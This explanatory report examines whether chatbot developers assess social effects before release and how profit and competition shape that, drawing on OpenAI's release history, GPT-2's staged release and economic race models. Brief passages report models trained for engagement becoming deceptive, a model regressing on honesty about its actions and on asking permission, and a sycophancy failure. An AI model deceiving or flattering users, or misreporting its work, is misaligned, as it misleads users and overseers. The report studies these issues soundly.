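# Do AI developers assess the social effects of chatbots before releasing them, and do commercial incentives decide?

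## What critics claim, and what assessing social effects would mean

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product offered for any use, from drafting letters to explaining algebra. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2025, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude together had billions of monthly users, according to *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026). People use these products for schoolwork and office work, and turn to them with health worries and sometimes loneliness. A chatbot's social effects are the resulting changes in wellbeing, relationships, work, learning, beliefs or institutions. Critics say that developers release chatbots without first studying these effects, and that commercial incentives explain why.

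### The criticism and the reply

In the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and Google responded with a chatbot named Bard, Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at UNSW Sydney, wrote that technology companies had spent years writing ethical frameworks and hiring scientists to apply them, but that "commercial pressure appears to be changing all that". The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted the article, *Chatbot revolution risks becoming a race of the reckless*, on 9 April 2023. Walsh's evidence was mostly the timing of company decisions. Microsoft let go of one of its AI ethics teams just as it announced that it would add ChatGPT to its software. Google had kept an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, from the public because of possible inaccuracies, but released Bard, which it built on LaMDA, after Microsoft put ChatGPT into Bing search. The Google case is stronger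 evidence because the underlying technology was the same and the competition had changed. But Walsh inferred the motive, writing only that Google "appears to have been goaded into action". The article criticises thin safeguards, weak oversight and secrecy about training data, but does not explicitly say that nobody had studied social effects.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York, came closer to saying that. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated the company's chief executive, West described "toxic competition" and "a race to the bottom" to a journalist. In the journalist's paraphrase, West also worried that products were appearing before anyone fully understood their behaviour, uses and misuses.

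In a May 2026 paper, Ghosh and colleagues object to the chatbot form itself, which they call "not a neutral interface choice". They argue that a chatbot's single confident answer discourages people from comparing sources, that workplaces then make its use routine, and that the resulting demand draws more investment into the same kind of product. They find it unsurprising that designers and investors favour such systems, given the returns on offer. They discuss testing only once, where they say that specialised mental-health chatbots are typically evaluated under controlled conditions, whereas people now use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support without comparable grounds for trusting them. They write about the effects of chatbots and do not examine what developers tested before release, and they say that the longer-term effects remain to be studied.

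Public officials have since taken up similar complaints. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and wrote that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as The News International reported in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Two days after he sued, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists pre-release safety evidence among ten gaps. Bonta and the committee both refer to safety, which may or may not include social effects.

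In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI said that it tests every new system rigorously and spent more than six months on GPT-4 before releasing it, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". In a later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company defended iterative deployment, its policy of releasing early and often, as a way to learn from real use and "give society time to adapt".

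### A claim of fact and a claim of cause

Critics claim that developers did not assess the social effects of chatbots before releasing them, and that commercial incentives are the reason. The first claim is factual and the second is causal, so they need different evidence.

A study of a chatbot's effects on its users, or on schools or workplaces, would count against the factual claim that developers don't assess social effects before release, if its date shows that the developer finished it before launch. This holds even if the study was never published. Evidence for the claim is harder to find. If a release document mentions no such study, that suggests none took place, because companies have reason to report work that reflects well on them, but it isn't proof. Testimony from people who ran the release is stronger evidence.

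Some cases fall in between. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had researchers working on emotional reliance, meaning users' dependence on a chatbot for support, but that their work had not yet become part of its pre-release checks. A company can therefore study an effect and still release products without taking the research into account. The factual claim is strongest in a narrower form, that no finding about social effects could have stopped the launch.

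The best evidence that commercial incentives decide whether developers assess social effects would be a record of managers dropping or shortening a study to meet a launch date or beat a rival. The claim would also be stronger if organisations under less commercial pressure assessed more. It would be weaker if nonprofit and university developers skipped the same studies, or if companies held back profitable products to carry them out.

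Developers might also release chatbots without assessing their social effects for reasons other than commercial incentives. One possible reason is that nobody knew how to assess them. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, found no official standard for evaluating social impacts, or even for deciding which impacts to evaluate. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that the field needs to adopt measurement methods from the social sciences. Another possible reason is that developers sincerely believe they learn more from real use than they would from a trial. Commercial incentives could still play a part in either case. Developers decide which research to fund, and a method may be missing because no one with the money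 had a reason to fund it.

"Commercial incentives" covers both the desire to make money and the fear of falling behind competitors. Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly see themselves in a race they cannot safely slow on their own. A non-profit could feel that pressure too.

A developer's legal form therefore matters to the argument. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend any surplus on its stated purpose. A for-profit company can pay its profits to its owners, and its directors answer to them. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose against the owners' returns, though they have considerable freedom in how they do so. Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. OpenAI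 began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit arm in 2019 and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, which a nonprofit foundation controls.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

In 2025, OpenAI described its training process, which follows the usual steps. It starts with a pre-trained model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what words come next. Engineers then train the model further on examples of ideal answers. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, and reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and how well users like them. The training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

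OpenAI next checks the candidate model in several ways. It runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge how it feels to use, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations test for dangerous or forbidden behaviour. For the most capable models, people inside and outside the company also do red teaming, which means deliberately attacking the model to find its failures. If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with the existing version's. Then it releases the model to everyone. For big launches, it also publishes a system card, which reports the safety tests.

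In the spring of 2025, the release process had few ways to detect social effects. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. The A/B test was the only check that involved ordinary people using the product for their own ends, and it recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These data show whether people like a new version but very little about how it affects them.

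### Three meanings of "assessment"

Much of the disagreement between critics and developers comes from using the word "assessment" for three different activities. Safety testing looks for dangerous abilities, misuse and forbidden outputs. A base-level evaluation measures properties of the model itself, such as bias or energy consumption, apart from any particular use. A society-level evaluation studies how a system affects people and institutions once it is in use. A developer who says "we tested it for six months" and a critic who says "nobody assessed it" can both be right if the developer means safety testing and the critic means society-level evaluation.

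Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, use bias to illustrate the difference between base-level and society-level evaluation. Counting stereotypes in a model's output is a base-level evaluation, but showing that those stereotypes contribute to systematic discrimination requires studying society. The boundary between base-level evaluation and safety testing is less clear, because a check for hateful output could count equally well as either.

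Reuel and colleagues also separate "evaluation", which applies criteria fixed in advance, from "assessment", which leaves room for findings that no one was looking for. They compare evaluation to a standardised test and assessment to an essay examination. The distinction matters for chatbots because an evaluation can detect only the effects that someone thought to test for.

### A list of social effects

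The most useful list of social impact categories comes from Solaiman and colleagues. They based it on two workshops with thirty experts, a session with thirty more researchers, and a year of literature reviews. Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Microsoft Research, so at least some large developers had access to the ideas by mid-2023. They define social impact as the effect of a system on people and society over any period, with a focus on harms that are active and measurable. Seven of their categories apply to a base system with no set use.

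| Base-level category | What an evaluator can measure | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Which traits a model associates with which groups | Tests often treat groups as simple either-or classes |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hateful or toxic output; whose values the answers favour | Norms differ between cultures, and automatic toxicity scorers have biases of their own |
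| Disparate performance | Accuracy for each language, dialect or group separately | Small groups supply too little data |
| Environmental costs and carbon emissions | Energy, computing time and emissions | No agreement on what belongs in the total |
| Privacy and data protection | How readily a model gives back personal details from its training text | Evaluators may lack the original data to check against |
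| Financial costs | The price of training and running a model, which can vary by language | Human labour and other costs are easy to miss |
| Data and content moderation labour | Pay, conditions and psychological support for the people who label data | Companies document little of this work |

Five broader categories apply to people and society. *Trustworthiness and autonomy* covers trust in the media, overreliance on a chatbot's answers, and people's privacy and sense of self. *Inequality, marginalisation and violence* includes abusive content and the erasure of communities, which can happen when a filter suppresses the language a group uses about itself. *Concentration of authority* covers surveillance, military use and the spread of one culture's norms through a product used worldwide. *Labour and creativity* covers jobs and the ownership of creative work. *Ecosystem and environment* covers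 environmental damage and widening gaps in resources.

Solaiman and colleagues offer less developed methods for these five than for the base system. For trust, they suggest surveying consumers in several countries repeatedly over time. Their suggestion for overreliance tests the model rather than people, by checking whether it declines to answer questions that rest on false premises. They note that fewer general evaluations exist for long-term effects, such as those on the economy and jobs. Neither education nor loneliness has its own heading, though they say the list is not exhaustive. Because the definition centres on harm, it leaves out benefits, which a fair assessment of a chatbot would also have to count.

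### The example of homework

Safety testers assessing a chatbot that helps children with homework would check whether a pupil could get instructions for making an explosive by presenting the request as chemistry revision. They would also check how the chatbot responds when a child mentions self-harm halfway through an essay, and whether a determined teenager could get it to produce sexual content.

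In a base-level evaluation, testers would give the model the same algebra problems in English and Bengali and compare the error rates. They might have it write a hundred word problems and count how often the engineers in them are men. They could also record how much energy each answer uses and how much money it costs, and check whether the model reveals personal details from its training data.

None of this would reveal whether the children learn anything. To find that out, researchers would have to give the chatbot to some classes and not to others for a term, then test all the pupils without it. They could also find out how many pupils hand in the chatbot's text as their own. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a framework by researchers at Google DeepMind, mentions this common concern and treats effects on society and the economy as a separate target of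 evaluation. The trial could also show whether pupils whose parents pay for a better version pull ahead, and whether users gradually move from asking for help with homework to confiding in the chatbot about their feelings, as Ghosh and colleagues describe.

Good results on tests of the model do not predict good results for pupils, and may even make them less likely. Pupils have to check the work of a chatbot that makes many mistakes, while one that is accurate, polite and free of stereotypes makes it much easier to skip the homework altogether. A developer could run the one-term comparison with a few hundred pupils before releasing the product generally. But it could not learn whether schools would give up setting essays, or employers would stop trusting grades, until a large share of pupils had the chatbot.

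## Whether social effects can be found before release

The difficulty with homework is one instance of a general problem that David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology and society, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. He concluded that by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as companies deploy it widely and it becomes part of social and economic life, which also makes it harder to change.

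Before launch, engineers could make a chatbot give pupils hints instead of finished essays without anyone having to change their habits. Two years later, pupils would expect finished essays, teachers would have rewritten their assignments, and other companies would have built products on the same model. The evidence for making the change might be much better by then, but far more people would object to it.

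Since some decisions about technology will turn out to be wrong, Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, rather than simply wait for the consequences. Small units, low fixed costs and a range of alternatives help. He also thought experience with similar technologies could help people avoid big mistakes, even when they knew little about the new one.

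Chatbots meet some of these conditions. A company can quickly change software on its own servers, which makes many errors cheap to correct. But several of the obstacles to correction that Collingridge identified also apply. Competition can lead rivals to keep improving the same kind of product instead of exploring alternatives. High capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure also hinder correction, and chatbots need expensive data centres.

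### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's answer to the dilemma is to release systems early, while they are relatively weak, and correct them as evidence comes in. It argues first that laboratory tests have limits. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what happened after the company began giving developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in June 2020. Staff had prepared largely for influence operations, which are organised campaigns to mislead the public, but they ended up stopping hundreds of actors who were misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Staff had also capped the length of the model's answers, because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading texts. A pilot study showed that the cap had little effect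 on policy violations, and staff came to suspect that short posts might be the greater risk.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a similar example from medicine. A tool that the health-software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

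Early release may also help institutions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. People and policymakers could then try weaker systems, discover their drawbacks and pass regulations "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI adds that most expert predictions have been wrong so far, which makes planning without experience very difficult.

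Releasing systems later could be worse, because developers would keep improving them in private and the public would eventually get a much more powerful system with no experience of weaker ones. OpenAI says that it once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which made great caution with early systems seem sensible. It now expects a series of steps, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one safe, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days.

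### What learning from use requires

Iterative deployment works only if someone measures the effects, the developer can withdraw the product, and people can recover from the harm. A launch to hundreds of millions of people only partly meets these conditions.

Social effects are hard to measure. Developers can learn little about them from records of use, and when everyone gets the product at once, there is no group without it for comparison. In March 2022, nearly nine months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that its internal studies of social impact had "often raised more questions than answers". It thought its models might already be having significant effects on the labour market but did not understand the net result. It published a research agenda on the labour effects of its code-writing models and invited outside researchers to help.

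Withdrawing a single version of a chatbot is easier. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can replace a faulty model for everyone, as it did after the sycophancy failure of April 2025. A developer loses that control once other people have copies of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer hosted access before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. Even a company that keeps its weights secret cannot easily reverse the effects of chatbots in general, because many users would move to a rival's product if it shut down its own.

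People can recover from some harms, as when a pupil catches up after skipping a term's practice, but suicide is irreversible. In a large launch, even a rare harm can affect many people before anyone recognises a pattern. A harm to one user in 100,000 would affect 3,000 people among 300 million users.

OpenAI's earlier releases came closer to meeting the conditions. GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT both began as private betas, and staff reviewed proposed uses and ran small pilots. As late as April 2023, OpenAI said that it released new systems gradually to "a steadily broadening group of people". But ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, according to *The Great AI Release*, an essay from the United Nations University. Developers had already been using related models for more than two years, as OpenAI could point out, but they were mostly building particular applications, so their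 experience provided little evidence of how teenagers would use a free chatbot at home. The company's best evidence for learning from use therefore supports small releases better than it supports the launch of ChatGPT.

Timing is another problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when AI is improving exponentially, developers who respond only to effects they can already observe will respond too late. He is writing about safety precautions generally, but his point also applies to slow social effects. Substantial research on them takes weeks, months and sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. If the developer replaces its model in the meantime, the results describe a version that people no longer use. They are still useful for effects that later versions share, such as the temptation to skip homework.

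### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had earlier been more cautious with GPT-2, a model it announced on 14 February 2019 that could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs. It built the model in four sizes. The larger ones generally wrote more convincingly, and OpenAI worried that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It therefore released the smallest first and studied the risks between releases (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

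| Month in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector and part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

Four outside partners got access to the larger GPT-2 models for research. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University studied whether people believed fake news written by GPT-2. They gave three sizes of the model the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each and chose the three or four most readable. Participants found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger models was about 75%, statistically similar to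 that for real articles.

In a follow-up study, Kreps and McCain automated the selection of stories and tested more of them. Stories from the largest model were only slightly more credible than those from the next largest, a smaller gain than the previous increase in model size had produced. This result was directly relevant to OpenAI's decision because it suggested that the final release would add less risk than the one before. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

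The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. The models then produced text that matched each ideology, and an existing detector caught only a small percentage of it. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how well software could detect GPT-2's text after further training. Both projects were still under way when OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2.

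OpenAI's own researchers also built a simple detector, which could tell the smallest model's text from human writing 88% of the time but the largest model's only 74% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. By November a stronger detector had reached about 95%. The researchers tested GPT-2 for bias and found that it tended to describe criminals as men and to associate "God" with Christianity. They also monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct evidence of actual misuse, though they warned that state-backed groups would be hard to observe.

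Meanwhile, a student at the Technical University of Munich built a copy of the model and decided not to publish it, but a group at Brown University released a similar one. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer stop a determined person. They gave this as one reason for releasing the largest model, along with the beneficial uses they had seen and the lack of evidence of serious misuse.

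The nine-month delay shows that a developer can study some social effects before a full release. The Cornell work measured how people responded, and follow-up research corrected an early impression that the second-largest model sometimes outperformed the largest. But most of the research tested the model or looked for malicious users. Nobody reported a trial of the model's effects on learning, employment or loneliness, although the researchers foresaw that schools might need ways to detect machine-written text. The delay also cost OpenAI less than it would now, because the company did not sell outside developers access to its models until 2020.

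The partners were not fully independent. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without its approval, though OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over unflattering results.

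Some researchers complained in 2019 that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to attract publicity. The announcement did attract attention, and Solaiman and colleagues thought that media coverage had prompted much of the online talk about misuse. But nine months of research and negotiation with partners is more than a publicity exercise would need. OpenAI later described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report, has disputed this, arguing that the staged release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He has a good case, since OpenAI released the model in steps and used what it learned from each.

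### Methods available before a wide launch

The most direct method is a trial like the one-term homework comparison, in which researchers randomly assign consenting users to the two groups. About 400 people per group would usually be enough to detect a fairly small average effect on test scores or mood, one-fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people normally differ). A large developer could easily afford trials of this size.

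Detecting rare harms takes far more people. If no case of a harm occurs among *n* users, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases could rule out a rate above one in 1,000, but not a lower one. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 people and a reliable way to recognise cases. This supports OpenAI's view that some effects appear only in wide use, but an initial release to 300,000 people would still be much smaller than a launch to hundreds of millions.

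Volunteers for a trial may also be less vulnerable than the general public, and a trial of individuals cannot show how a school changes when every pupil has a chatbot. A developer could learn more by giving whole schools or towns access in random order. Staggered access is at least conceivable for a leading commercial model. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer, though for security reasons.

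Testing a chatbot on simulated users is faster than testing it on real people and puts nobody at risk. Testers can have another model play a lonely teenager through hundreds of long conversations and count how often the chatbot flatters the user or discourages contact with friends. These tests show how the chatbot behaves but not how it affects a real teenager, because a simulated one cannot become lonelier.

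Companies sometimes act on tests of a model's behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become worse at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. Neither finding was about social effects, but the decision shows that poor test results can stop a launch.

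Expert panels can identify effects that developers have not considered. Teachers could have warned about homework, and therapists about people relying on a chatbot for comfort. Panels are worse at judging how common or serious an effect will be, as OpenAI found when its early focus on influence operations proved too narrow. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), Daniel Carpenter suggests a way to estimate the size of severe harms. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter proposes that it require the same for the worst AI risks. This could help with harms that somebody has already thought of, but it would not uncover unexpected ones.

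Developers can also study similar products, as Collingridge recommended. This is the only one of these methods that can reveal slow changes in institutions before a product launches, because people have already been using the older products for years. It works badly for features that no earlier product had. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers had few close equivalents to study, but later developers could study ChatGPT's users. The dilemma is therefore a better excuse for the developer of the first general-purpose chatbot than for later developers, particularly once researchers had begun running trials after launch.

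### Science first, or a more resilient society

Under the release order proposed in UNU's essay, developers would have given priority to scientific uses, where peer review and repeated experiments can catch errors. Public access would have followed in phases, starting with lower-risk uses, while governments prepared rules, retraining and lessons in how to use AI. The essay acknowledges that keeping AI within institutions was impractical, because openly available models would have reached the public anyway and companies were under competitive pressure. Restriction would also have denied people benefits such as tools for disabled users. GPT-2 was quickly copied, which supports the claim that open models would have reached the public anyway.

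The proposal would have allowed more time but produced little of the missing evidence. Giving a model to scientists to analyse data would not have shown how it affects children's homework or lonely people's friendships. The essay's main example, AlphaFold, is a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so its success is weak evidence about who should get a chatbot first. The phased public access would have been more informative if somebody had measured the effects of each phase.

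If developers cannot find every effect in advance, society also needs to cope better with the ones they miss. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think making models behave well is only part of the answer. They accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. A school could apply their approach by moving some assessment into supervised exams, which would limit the damage from cheating with any chatbot.

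Resilience takes time to build, however, and adoption can be quicker. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that the use of AI in US critical infrastructure is already growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. A school cannot redesign its exams in the five days that ChatGPT took to reach a million users. Schools, employers and health services would also bear much of the work and cost, though they do not choose the launch date. Developers could help by giving them advance notice and sharing data on how people use the product.

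## How profit and competition could shape a release decision

For a large developer, the main drawback of a trial such as the homework comparison is that it delays the launch by at least a term, and rivals may release their own products in the meantime. A company's willingness to wait depends on how much business it expects to lose and how much of the harm it would have to pay for if it skipped the trial. Economists have found reasons to expect companies to do too little assessment, but also reasons to expect markets to reward it.

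### Four pressures against assessment

Schools that rewrite their exams because of chatbots can't charge developers for the work. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on people other than those who made the decision. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, gives reduced trust in online sources as an example. That harm is so diffuse that it may be difficult to hold any one company liable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that appear late or are hard to trace. Many social effects fit that description. Harm to users can also hurt the developer, since dissatisfied customers can leave. But people don't leave over an effect they haven't noticed, and someone who has come to depend on a chatbot for companionship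 may use it more.

A company may also gain from being first. Mims (2023), in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs*, explained that early release gave Microsoft and OpenAI huge amounts of data on how people use chatbots, which they could use to improve their products. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the rival company Huggingface, told Mims that firms without such data had to spend up to millions of dollars on worse substitutes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, also point out that an assistant is harder to replace once it has learned a user's preferences.

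The size of this advantage is disputed. Writers in Lawfare argue that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover dominant, and that rivals quickly copy what the leader discovers. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Google and Anthropic both launched chatbots after OpenAI and still attracted many users. But managers who believe in a first-mover advantage will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

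Investors also put pressure on developers, because training a leading model is very expensive and those who pay for it expect the business to grow. A study of a chatbot's social effects does not increase short-term sales, and may reduce them if it finds harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety more than is efficient. This judgement about incentives is plausible, but it is not a measurement of how managers behave.

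Targets within a company can have a similar effect. Developers such as OpenAI have set targets for user numbers, and staff who have to meet them will tend to favour changes that bring people back. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win sales, votes or social media engagement from simulated audiences. The models became more successful but less honest, for instance by misdescribing products or inflating the number of deaths in a news story. Real people might have caught some of these falsehoods, but the experiment shows how a model can become deceptive without anyone intending it, which could happen even in a company with no rivals.

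### An illustration with two firms

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms compete in a market worth 100. If they launch together, each earns 50. If only one firm skips assessment, it earns 70 and the other earns 30. An unassessed product causes 40 of harm to the public, but assessment lets the firm fix enough problems to reduce this to 10. Each firm bears a share *s* of the harm from its own product, through lawsuits, fines or lost goodwill. The table shows each firm's earnings minus its share of the harm.

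| | Rival assesses | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm assesses | 50 − 10*s* | 30 − 10*s* |
| Firm skips | 70 − 40*s* | 50 − 40*s* |

Skipping brings in 20 more whatever the rival does, either 70 instead of 50 or 50 instead of 30. It also causes 30 more harm, of which the firm pays 30*s*. The firm therefore does better by skipping whenever 30*s* is less than 20, or *s* is below two thirds.

Suppose each firm bears a quarter of the harm. Both skip the assessment, and each is left with 40. If both assessed, each would have 47.5, and the total public harm would be 20 instead of 80. Both firms would prefer that outcome, but neither can bring it about alone, and a firm that assessed while the other skipped would have only 27.5.

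Without a rival, a firm would earn 100 whether or not it assessed the chatbot, so it would assess if it bore any of the harm. If assessment cost it 5 in fees and lost sales, it would still assess whenever *s*, its share of the harm, was above one sixth. A company that cares only about profit can therefore still be careful, as long as it faces little competition and bears some of the harm.

Now suppose that one of the two developers is a nonprofit that counts all the harm from its product as its own loss. If its rival skips the assessment, assessing leaves the nonprofit with 30 − 10 = 20, and skipping leaves it with 50 − 40 = 10. If its rival assesses, assessing leaves it with 40 and skipping with 30. The nonprofit therefore assesses in both cases, even though this cuts its market share from 50 to 30 when the rival skips. Any developer loses market share by taking time to assess, but in this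 example only one that disregards enough of the harm skips the assessment.

However, the nonprofit's choice depends on which harms it counts. Suppose harm rises with the number of users, and the nonprofit also counts the harm from its rival's product. If it assesses its product while its rival skips assessment, it earns 30 and the two products cause 62 of harm. If it skips as well, it earns 50 and they cause 80. Earnings minus harm come to −32 in the first case and −30 in the second, so the nonprofit narrowly prefers to skip. Sarah Bird, a leader of Microsoft's responsible AI team, made a related argument to Mims in 2023. She said the company's leaders felt "enormous urgency" to bring the technology to market because others might not build it as responsibly. A developer can sincerely believe this, but the belief is also convenient if the developer wants to win the market.

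### Models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed that developers may neglect safety even when a disaster would harm them too. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

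Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

In this model, *μ* is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners on safety, and *e* is the enmity between teams. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces that chance to zero. Risk also falls as *μ* rises, because teams then gain less by cutting corners. More teams usually increase the danger, but not always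 when each team knows only its own capability.

Surprisingly, the chance of disaster in the same example rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five when the teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

Nonprofits or governments could race in the same way, because enmity need not involve money. But the model has a single decisive prize, whereas chatbot developers release one version after another. The model also assumes that the winner loses everything in a disaster, but a developer would not lose everything if its chatbot led pupils to learn less algebra. The model therefore shows that competition can reduce caution, but not how much competition affects research on social effects.

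Askell and colleagues include evaluating a system's social impact before release in their definition of responsible development. Their argument also covers competition that has no end point. When one company speeds up by cutting such evaluation, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and they may all end up in roughly the same positions as before but with riskier products. Drug companies also benefit from getting to market quickly. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't cut this kind of work is that regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for more of their failures.

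Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain more from shared restraint and lose more if everyone abandons it. It also helps if a company loses little when others abandon restraint and gains little by abandoning it itself. In the two-firm example, trust alone would not be enough with *s* at one quarter, because a firm would skip the assessment even if it were certain its rival would do one. Real companies interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can respond to what the other did last time. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-driven to examine a bad case, but they do not find this plausible and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

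### Newer models and an experiment

Choi and colleagues model when two competing firms release their products. Each can launch immediately or spend a period on beta testing, which may reveal that its product is unsafe. A firm that launches first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows later. Both firms may launch early for fear of losing customers, even if beta testing would reveal every unsafe product and an early launch would teach them nothing more. This is more likely when the products are similar, because if one is safe the other probably is too, and the firms can then expect to compete for the same market.

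When testing is poor, each firm may instead wait for its rival to launch first, to see what goes wrong in public, even though the two would earn more in total if both launched. Competition can therefore delay releases as well as hasten them. Choi and colleagues assume that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which would not be true of lasting changes in schools.

Several other recent models deal with catastrophe rather than social effects. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect the technology to leave them worse off. Staying out would not protect them, because a catastrophe caused by someone else would affect them anyway. Having more competitors also leads each firm to spend a larger share of its resources on speed, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition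 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can watch each other and change speed. The firms can restrain themselves without government help if the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits is high enough, but they race if it is low. By the same logic, firms have little reason to hold back over loneliness or weaker schoolwork, which would hardly threaten their profits. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to one another. Whether openness helps therefore depends partly on whether companies can react to what they learn.

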